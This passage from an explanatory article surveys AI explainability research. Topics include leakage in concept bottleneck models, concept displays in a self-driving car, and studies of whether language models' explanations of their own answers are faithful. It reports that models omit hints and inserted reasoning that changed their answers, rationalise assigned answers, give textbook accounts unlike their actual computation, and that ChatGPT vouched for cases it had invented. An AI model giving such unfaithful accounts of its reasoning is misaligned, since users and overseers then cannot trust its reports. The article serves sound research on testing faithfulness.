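Here *y* is the correct answer, *c* is the set of yes-or-no concept values, *ĉ* is the set of graded values, and *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about *y*. The difference is how much more someone could learn about the answer from values such as 0.9 than from a plain "yes".

Joint training can make leakage much worse. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray networks with only one concept each. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the true value predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.80, and an independently trained network had an error of 0.79. The jointly trained network had an error of 0.44, although it was supposed to use only the same concept. Its concept value must have included much additional information about the arthritis grade.

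In the cockpit example, the value for "crosswind above limit" might also be high for airports that rarely appear in the training data. The pilot would then see "crosswind" as the reason for rejecting North, when part of the reason was that North was rare in that data. If she tested the explanation by setting the value to 0, she would remove both influences, so the result would seem to confirm it.

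Rounding every value to yes or no closes most of this channel. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), networks with uninformative concepts had high accuracy with graded values but near-chance accuracy with yes-or-no values. Rounding also removes the difference between 0.55 and 0.95, which a pilot may want to know. The paper recovers some of this information with repeated runs, much as in Elton's method for estimating confidence. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the digit images than they expected, so rounding doesn't close the channel completely.

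### Reading a concept from the wrong evidence

A model can predict a concept correctly without using the evidence that the concept's name suggests. Margeloiu and colleagues used several methods to map which pixels affected each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not pick out the leg. The researchers caution that these methods may not suit concept bottleneck models, so this evidence is weaker than the X-ray result.

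The bird labels probably explain the maps. Koh and colleagues had cleaned them up by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A network could therefore recognise a crow by its overall shape and infer its wing colour from the species. The explanation "a crow, because its wings are black" would then reverse the order of the network's reasoning.

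Similarly, an assistant could learn to predict "North's runway wet" from the month. The prediction would be right on most winter flights but wrong on a dry January day, and high test accuracy might hide the problem. Engineers can check for it by changing the month while keeping the rain and the runway report the same.

Concepts can still make a network less dependent on irrelevant evidence. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2 per cent. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds during training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

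### Missing concepts and expensive labels

A strict bottleneck, like an itemised score, cannot use anything missing from its list, such as the hours of North's fire crew. A less strict one may pass that information through another concept. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent yes-or-no concepts. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of them applied, but they gave the network only two of the three concepts.

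The two known concepts settle the answer when they agree, but when they disagree the answer depends on the third, which has to be guessed. The best possible score from these two concepts alone is therefore 0.875, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A jointly trained network scored 0.999 because it had encoded information about the third concept in its values for the other two, each of which predicted the third fairly well.

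A faithful bottleneck would have scored lower, so developers who judge a network by accuracy alone will prefer the one that leaks. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incomplete concept lists are normal outside research datasets, because people cannot easily foresee every concept a task will need. He concludes that some leakage is necessary for good accuracy, and that it is benign if correcting the concepts still improves the predictions. This standard is reasonable for a tool that people correct, but it does not help a pilot who only reads the explanation, because she would not know what unnamed information the network had used.

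Longer lists take more work to label. Radiologists had to supply ten values for each of the 36,369 examples in the X-ray data, more than 360,000 in all. But with these labels, the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training data to perform about as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. For diversions, software can label "crosswind above limit" from recorded winds with almost no effort, but an expert would have to judge each radar image to label "storm likely to block the approach".

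### What the remedies give up

One remedy is to represent each concept by a list of numbers, called a concept embedding, instead of a single value. This gives the network room for details that "crosswind: 0.9" leaves out, and accuracy suffers less when the set of concepts is incomplete, but the pilot can't read those details. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that such models leak information about the task by design, and also leak information between concepts.

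Another remedy is a side channel, a path that carries information from the input to the decision without passing through the concepts. It lets the network use the fire crew's hours even if nobody has listed them as a concept. Koh and colleagues point out that a side channel may also carry information about the listed concepts. If information about the crosswind also reached the decision through the side channel, setting the crosswind value to 0 would remove only part of its influence. Mahinpei and colleagues found that an extra, unlabelled unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the listed ones.

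The designers could display how much of South's lead comes from the side channel. If the side channel contributed 0.2 of the 2.4 lead, the pilot could rely on the named concepts for most of the explanation. If it contributed 2.0, the assistant should not present the crosswind as the reason.

Developers can also have one language model propose the concepts and another model label the examples, which saves most of the human work. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, networks built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, so the proposed lists are incomplete too. The method also needs concepts that people can put into words and models that can recognise them in specialised data. A language model could suggest "low visibility", for example, but radar specialists would still have to check the labels.

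### Concepts in a real self-driving car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested concept explanations outside the laboratory. They worked with Motional, which develops self-driving cars, and put a safety driver in one of its experimental cars on a closed course and a private lot.

The car's planner generates 146 possible paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and follows the best. The researchers replaced the final scoring layer with one part that estimates the concepts for each path and another that scores the path from those estimates. They trained only these two parts. The concepts described types of situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "at an intersection" and "close to cyclist", and a screen in the car showed them as percentages. In simulation, the new planner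 drove almost exactly as well as the original.

The study describes three episodes. In the first, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When he moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car drove on.

In another part of the test area, the car stopped beside a traffic cone while the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle ahead. The car stopped in the same place even after the team removed the cone. The driver had wrongly thought the cone caused the stop, and the planner seemed to be reacting to a nonexistent vehicle.

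The last episode mattered most for safety. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. Engineers later found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. The absence of the concept gave the driver useful information that a short explanation of the car's action alone would probably have left out.

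These episodes are encouraging, but they don't establish that the explanations were faithful. In the pick-up zone, the car used a different version of the system, in which the original planner made the decisions and the concept estimates were computed alongside it, so the explanation was post-hoc. Removing the cone tested the driver's theory rather than the explanation. A direct test would have been to set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero inside the network and see whether the car drove on.

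The concept estimates were also poor. On data held back from training, their average accuracy was 54 per cent, and only 23 per cent of the detections were correct. Yet the new planner matched the original's choices with a reported accuracy of 94 to 95 per cent. Eight or ten labels such as "at an intersection" could hardly pick out one path from 146 by their plain meaning, so the values probably carried a good deal of leaked information. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. The car's decisions did pass through these values, but that does not show that the values represented the concepts named on the screen.

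In an online follow-up study, 120 people watched videos of the episodes and rated how far they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken theory. Agreement averaged 3.37 out of 7 among those who saw the concept explanations and 5.46 among those who saw only a general statement that the car had learned from human drivers. The researchers dropped a fourth episode from the analysis after discovering that the concept on the screen had not caused the braking. This wrong explanation had also persuaded people, with a statistically significant effect, so the ratings cannot show which explanations were true.

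### Concept layers in language models

A concept layer is harder to build into a language model, because the next word may depend on almost anything people write about. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Chung-En Sun, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues began with text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. A language model proposed the concepts, and software labelled each text by measuring how closely it matched each concept. For models that write text, the researchers added a side channel and trained it to exclude information about the named concepts, so that users could change the text by changing a concept.

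In February 2026, the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a general language model with eight billion weights that applies the idea. The company says three sources contribute to each word's score: about 33,000 concepts with human labels, about 100,000 that the model discovered during training, and a remainder that belongs to no concept. The contributions add up to the score, so a user can see which concepts raised the score for "South" and reduce the influence of one of them.

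These are the company's own descriptions, and an exact sum is not evidence that the labels are accurate. Guide Labs published the model's weights, so outsiders can run the tests that exposed leakage in image networks. They could round the named concepts to yes or no and measure how much worse the predictions get, or change a concept and check whether the text changes as its label implies. They would also need to examine the discovered concepts, whose meaning someone has to infer.

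Even with perfect labels, this design explains only one word at a time. If the assistant writes three paragraphs comparing the airports before it recommends South, the concepts behind the word "South" might be little more than "repeats the conclusion above". The pilot would have to trace the crosswind's influence back through the earlier text, and she has no time to do that.

### The argument over building explanation in

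Rudin's case for readable models is strongest where a user must act on the explanation. With a concept layer, the explanation is part of the computation, and the pilot can correct it. A weighted sum also avoids the disagreement between attribution methods that led Swamy and colleagues to call for networks people can interpret by design. In the example, removing the crosswind lowers South's lead by 2.7 whether or not the other concepts are present, so every method from the table of weather and runway scores would give it the same credit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes the growing interest in such designs to doubts about the robustness and fidelity of post-hoc explanations.

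This advantage applies only after the concept layer. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that their system can attribute a stop to "approaching stopped vehicle" but can't explain why it detected that concept.

Whether a self-explaining network is less accurate than an ordinary one depends on the task. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, compared an ordinary image network with ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with typical parts from the training images. Both identified 99.4 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, but on bird photographs the ordinary network scored 79.1 per cent and ProtoPNet 66.4 per cent.

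The same paper shows that engineers may not have to start again to get a readable final step. A trained network still had an accuracy of 78.6 per cent on birds after only its last layer was replaced with a comparison to typical examples. A more detailed version, which also used earlier layers, had an accuracy of only 52.8 per cent. These explanations consist of example images rather than named concepts, but engineers can also add named concepts to a trained network, as the self-driving car shows.

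Some reported gains in accuracy come from making the decision depend less on the explanation. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, tested three designs on photographs of 50 animal species. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's design scored 76.41 per cent, a concept bottleneck 81.61 and Sarkar and Vijaykeerthy's design 85.70. But this last design makes its prediction from the ordinary network and only trains the concepts to agree with it, so it is better classed with the networks that give an explanation as a second output.

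The extra computing is a weaker objection. Sarkar and colleagues' design needed about 1.5 times the storage and training time of a concept bottleneck, but about 60 per cent of what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's design needed. Developers pay for this once. Labels and expert checks are likely to cost more, and developers would have to extend them whenever they added a concept.

The most serious limit is coverage, because engineers would need a learned concept layer mainly for inputs such as the radar images. They can calculate values for wind, fuel and runway length directly from measurements. "Storm over North" would be a good concept for the radar images because the pilot can check it against her own radar display and correct it if it is wrong. "Risk of turbulence on the approach" would also be in plain English, but she would have nothing to check it against.

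## Whether a language model's account of its own answer is true

A language model does not need a concept layer to explain itself in the pilot's terms. It can answer "Why not North?" in a second or two, then answer a follow-up question about fuel. The explanation will almost certainly be fluent, but it may not describe how the model reached its decision. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and some results seem to contradict each other because the tests measure different things.

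### How the model writes "because"

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time. It converts all the text so far into activations, computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose it has been given the weather reports and has written "Divert South". When the pilot types "Why not North?", her question becomes part of the text, and the model produces its explanation by the same procedure, picking "Because", then "the", then "crosswind".

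When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and produces text that suits the question, without examining the earlier run. Advait Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that this text is therefore not an explanation. Asking for the answer and the reason in a single prompt doesn't help, because the reason still isn't grounded in the mechanism. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, produce what he calls "mechanismal" explanations, which are grounded in how the model behaves. Sarkar calls a language model's statements about its own answers "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they describe. He thinks even "rationalisation" implies too much self-reflection.

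New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. This did not verify the case, because both answers came from the same model.

If a model has no access to information about how it produced an answer, its explanation cannot reflect that information. Sarkar's argument depends on this lack of access, but language models do have some access. While a model writes its explanation, its attention layers can draw on activations from earlier in the text, including those from just before it wrote "South". The model also still has the weather reports, so it could in effect work through the decision again. Nothing guarantees that it does either. The argument therefore shows that self-explanations can't be assumed to be faithful,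 but not that they never are.

### Reasoning before the answer, and an account after it

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer. This text can influence the answer because it is part of the model's input when it generates the answer. An explanation that a user requests after the answer cannot have influenced it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that a model's account of its answer can leave out reasoning that affected it. The researchers inserted text into models' chains of thought as if the models had written it. Every model gave the tracked type of answer in more than 99 per cent of responses without the insertions, but much less often with them, so the chain of thought was affecting the output. When asked to explain their answers, however, the models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning, and they were least likely to mention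 it when it was extreme. Qwen3-235B disclosed extreme insertions only 17.9 per cent of the time and plausible ones more often.

A chain of thought can also contain many steps that make no difference to the model's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looked for "consequential" steps, which affect the answer. In a set of 100 examples, 58 per cent of responses contained at least one, but only 15 per cent did when the prompt included a cue that suggested an answer. The share of all steps that were consequential also fell, from 5.0 to 1.4 per cent. Some of the other steps may have been redundant rather than irrelevant, since a model can make the same point twice. Even so, a pilot who reads a clear argument from wind to runway to "South" cannot tell which steps affected the recommendation.

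Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards creates another problem, because the model then has an answer to defend. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested three small models with several kinds of hint. In one, the researchers wrote an answer for the model and asked the model to explain it. This led to motivated reasoning (arguing towards the hinted answer) more often than did a suggestion from an "expert" or a tag marking one option as correct.

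The pilot's question puts the assistant in a similar position, except that the assistant did produce this answer. Engineers could test how much that matters by changing "South" to "North" in the conversation record and asking "Why not South?" If the assistant defends North just as confidently, its defence of South is poor evidence of how it chose South.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can also test a model's explanation by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, its explanation should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that models don't always report what influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models that write a chain of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always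 Say What They Think* (2025).

The cockpit assistant's engineers could add the sentence "The operations manager prefers South" to the airport notices. If the recommendation then changes from North to South and the explanation mentions only the crosswind, the explanation has left out something that affected the decision.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a language model to judge this. If a professor's hint suggests option B, the response counts only if it makes clear that the suggestion led the model to choose B. A response that mentions the professor's view but chooses A does not count.

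The same paper argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection is reasonable, because all short explanations leave things out. If North and South were nearly equal and the manager's preference decided between them, "because of the crosswind" could be true but incomplete, and the pilot would still want to know about the manager.

A model could also do well on a simple hint test by mentioning everything. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure that accounts for this, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each piece of inserted text, *I* is 1 if the model's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't, and *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between them over the whole dataset:

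Phi-CCT = Corr(*I*, *M*)

Suppose engineers make 100 insertions in the cockpit assistant's input, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changes | 16 | 4 |
| Recommendation stays the same | 24 | 56 |

The assistant mentions 80 per cent of the insertions that changed its recommendation, which sounds good. But it also mentions 30 per cent of those that didn't, so the correlation is only

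(16 × 56 − 4 × 24) / √(20 × 80 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.41

If the model mentioned every insertion, it would include all 20 that mattered, but the correlation could not be calculated because *M* would never vary.

Hint tests also depend on hints influencing models' answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that this is becoming less common as models improve, which leaves the tests with less to measure. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models and found that between 43 and 58 per cent of answers agreed with the cue. The rate was highest when the user stated a preference explicitly and lowest when a software tool only implied one. But these figures include answers that would have agreed with the cue anyway, so they don't show how often hints still change answers.

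### How Claude added 36 and 59

A stronger test compares a model's account with a measurement of what it computed. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the graph estimated the size of the sum, another determined the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

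The account was plausible, and the method it described does give 95. The model presumably learned this description from texts in which people explain addition. It could learn to add without using that method, and nothing in its training required its description to match the method it used.

A cockpit assistant could have the same problem. Flight manuals and training material contain many accounts of how pilots choose a diversion airport, so a language model could easily give the textbook order of weather first, then runway, then fuel, regardless of how it had compared the airports.

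This is one of the clearest demonstrations of an unfaithful self-explanation, because the researchers had evidence about the computation itself. But one sum doesn't show how often such mismatches occur, and researchers can't easily trace thousands of decisions because each graph takes so long to interpret.

### Changing only the wording

A faithful report should also stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested this on models' reports of their own state. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, they rated how "aversive" their state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

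The models could also use a tool that was described as resetting their internal processing and relieving strain. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on every model, and none on Claude Opus 4.5. The soothing description produced the drop even when the tool's reply was neutral. In two of the four models, an explicit instruction to ignore such language did not remove the effect.

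These ratings are not explanations of decisions, so the result doesn't show that the models would also misreport why they chose something. Szeider also acknowledges that the wording may have changed some internal state that the models then reported faithfully. Either way, the ratings didn't reflect progress on the task.

The closest equivalent in the cockpit is a statement such as "I am confident in South". Engineers could relabel the assistant's weather source as a "precision weather source" without changing any of its data. If the assistant then expressed more confidence, the label would have caused the increase.

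### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne and colleagues found a more positive result when they asked what an explanation helps people predict. For example, if the assistant rejects North because a 36-knot crosswind exceeds the 30-knot limit, an observer should expect it to reconsider North when the crosswind is 20 knots. If it still recommends South, the explanation may have misled the observer.

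Researchers had a language model answer a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. They then took another case from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. A second language model guessed how the first model would answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.

The measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

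NSG = (*A*_with − *A*_without) / (1 − *A*_without)

Here *A*_with and *A*_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is about 33 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative score means that accuracy fell.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors. The explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, for an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The benefit depended heavily on the subject, with an average NSG of 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

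Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a model with no inside information. The researchers therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
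| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In every model family, models explained their own answers better than another model did, even when the other model was stronger. Gemma 3 models do not write a chain of thought, so at least for these models, the advantage cannot come from access to one.

However, the other models' explanations provided roughly 90 per cent of the benefit, because a capable model can work out which factors a sensible decision-maker would consider, and the models under test usually decided sensibly. The pilot most needs a faithful explanation when the assistant does not decide sensibly, for example when it scores North low because North was rare in its training data. These averages don't show whether the assistant's own explanation would reveal that reason.

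Some explanations also made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest model gave highly misleading explanations in about 15 per cent of cases, and the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models whose figures they list did so in 6 to 9 per cent.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle it had given cannot explain both choices.

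The researchers examined which features were most often associated with misleading explanations in two of the datasets. In predictions of people's income, these were mostly relevant factors such as education and occupation, rather than race or sex. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used these factors, and were not mainly hiding bias. This finding offers little reassurance to a pilot, because an explanation of a diversion also has to describe relevant factors, such as wind and runway length.

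*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) is less positive about self-explanations, which it tested on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. They were fluent and took little compute but were only weakly faithful, and post-hoc methods were substantially more reliable. Faithfulness sometimes fell further when the model's answer was wrong. These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, because an explanation can improve predictions and still be less faithful than one from a slower method. The paper also uses the self-explanation to guide the post-hoc search, which reduces the computation needed. If the cockpit assistant cited the crosswind, for instance, the software could test the crosswind first.

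### Do the tests suit language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Many of these tests change the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a trivial edit such as removing a comma can change its answer. It can also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, it may still classify a review as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion.

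Researchers can deal with randomness by running each test many times. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well an observer who always knew a model's most likely answer would do. For Qwen3-32B, this observer would reach an NSG of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for the predictors that read its explanations, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. To account for sensitivity to trivial edits, researchers can compare the effect of changing the crosswind with that of an edit such as removing a comma.

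The last objection seems weaker. If an explanation cites certain words but removing them does not change the answer, this is usually a reason to doubt the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. A more serious problem, which they also point out, is that artificial changes can make a text so unnatural that the model behaves differently. Mayne and colleagues reduced this problem by using real cases.

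Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. In medicine, a language model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Advait Sarkar similarly suggests that a system should state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. This would work well for choosing between South and North, because the pilot can judge an argument about wind without knowing where it came from. But she can't learn from an argument how the assistant decides, which she needs to know to judge how far to trust it on other flights. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

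### Does a model have inside information about itself?

The small advantage of self-explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study suggests that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Under the strict definition in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), the model must be able to get this information from its internal states, and an observer who sees only its input and output must be unable to recover it reliably.

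One example that fails this standard is a model's report of its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. One study found that a model could report its temperature after writing a sentence. Later work found that the model was judging by the style of its text. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature regardless of the setting. Another model that read the same text could estimate the temperature just as well.

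In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested privileged access by having models predict behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about what it would do, such as "Would your answer to this be even or odd?" They trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models then predicted, without a chain of thought, how Llama would respond to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Llama's accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour.

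Without special training, models were poor at predicting their own behaviour, doing about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Even trained models failed on longer tasks, such as predicting features of a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may succeed by internally working out its answer and then reporting something about it. This would give it inside information about what it would recommend, but not necessarily about why.

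### Putting a thought into the model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed models' internal states directly to test whether the models could report them. He recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control prompt, which left a pattern that represented "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

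Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified an injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials, under the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models reported one. The models detected the injection before they had written anything that could have revealed it, so they weren't just inferring it from their own text. But Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may have made up other details in their replies, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense". More capable models generally did better, so newer ones may exceed 20 per cent.

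Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the pilot's question. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's answer, and the model later described it as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that word, the model described it as intentional. This is evidence against the strictest form of Sarkar's argument, since the model's account of its earlier output depended on its earlier activations. But the second account was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

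Later studies question what the injection result means. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) roughly reproduced Lindsey's results for detecting injections, using Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B. They then added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Both models frequently reported an injection in these trials too. When prompt manipulation was added as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be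 noticing that something is unusual.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. They attribute the ability mostly to the training that turns a language model into an assistant, rather than to its initial training on text.

### Which results conflict

Singh and colleagues dispute what Lindsey's detection result shows. A general sense that something is unusual could explain why Claude detected an injection, but it can't easily explain why Claude named the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that open-source models were unreliable at naming concepts. Neither they nor Singh and colleagues tested Claude, because the experiment requires access to its activations, so the disagreement about Claude is unresolved.

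Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' test requires privileged access, but they object that a model could pass it by working through its answer again, without representing its own internal states. This matters for whether models introspect, but much less for the pilot. If the assistant could reliably predict that it would recommend North at 20 knots, she wouldn't care how it did so.

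In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found mixed evidence for privileged access. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a question would be correct, using either that model's activations or another model's. The model's own activations gave no clear advantage across the full test sets, because different models tended to get the same questions right. On questions where the models differed, they gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. The models never had to describe anything in words, and a self-explanation may not contain this information even where the activations do.

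Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that a model can become good at making decisions before it becomes good at explaining them. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much each cared about a washing machine's noise and price. The training included only choices. At one stage, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but the weights it reported giving each factor correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

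The researchers also trained pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how faithfully they reported them. The parts of the model involved in choosing and in reporting overlapped more in the faithful models, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the less faithful ones. Measuring this overlap is a promising way to check faithfulness without trusting what a model writes, though it has worked only in this narrow setting so far. Because models that make similar choices can differ in faithfulness, a manufacturer can't cite an assistant's good record of recommendations as evidence that its explanations are faithful.

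### What the pilot can do with a fluent answer

Suppose the assistant tells the pilot, "I ruled out North because its crosswind is 36 knots, above the limit of 30." If both figures are right, she has a good reason to avoid North on this flight, but she can't conclude that the crosswind led to the recommendation. Asking the assistant "Are you sure that was the reason?" is unlikely to help, for the same reason that the New York lawyer's question to ChatGPT didn't help.

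She would learn more by running a quick version of the investigators' test, asking the assistant to redo the comparison with a 20-knot crosswind at North. The assistant could also run this check itself before showing her a reason. If its answers vary, it would have to repeat the comparison several times, but for a few airports this might take only seconds.

A safer design would keep the language model out of the decision. A separate program could score the airports, and the language model would only put the itemised score into words. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend this use of language models to make faithful but technical explanations easier to understand. They warn that a model may still leave out causes or invent them, so the software should check each sentence against the scores before the pilot sees it.

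## Training models to put internal activations into words

If a language model makes the recommendation itself, developers can train it, or a second model, to describe the activations behind that recommendation. Researchers call a model trained for this an activation verbaliser. Training on ordinary text teaches a model to write explanations that resemble people's. Developers training an activation verbaliser also check its words against something known about the network or its input, and the methods differ mainly in what they check against.

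| Method | Input | Output | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-description | A question about a feature, an activation or part of the prompt | A short statement | Agreement with an interpretability tool or experiment |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question about them | An answer | Agreement with a known fact about the text behind the activations |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few short paragraphs | A description from which a second model can rebuild the activation |

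### Learning from an answer key

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on three kinds of question that existing tools could answer.

The first question is what a feature represents. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" all activate a feature, a good answer is "city names". The researchers took features of Llama 3.1 8B that already had labels on Neuronpedia. They inserted each feature's numbers into the explainer's input in place of a word and trained the explainer to produce the label.

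In the second task, the explainer had to predict whether replacing some of a model's activations would change its answer, and if so, to what. For example, a model that reads "Paris is the capital of" normally continues with "France". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded its answer.

The third task is to identify which words in the input affected the model's answer. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict how the model's answer would change without the hint.

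All three kinds of training minimise

ℒ = −E[ log *p*(*T*(*M*, *q*) | *q*) ]

where *q* is the question, *M* is the model to explain, *T*(*M*, *q*) is the answer from the tool or experiment, and *p* is the probability the explainer gives that answer. The explainer therefore gets no credit for a convincing answer that disagrees with the measurement.

For the second and third tasks, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the explainer predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be. The model they explained was Qwen3-8B.

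| Explainer | Changing an activation | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. Training made a large difference, and Qwen explained itself better than Llama did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But Singh and colleagues' objection to Binder and colleagues' test applies here too. Qwen may work out its answer again without the hint, which could explain part of its 25-point advantage on this task.

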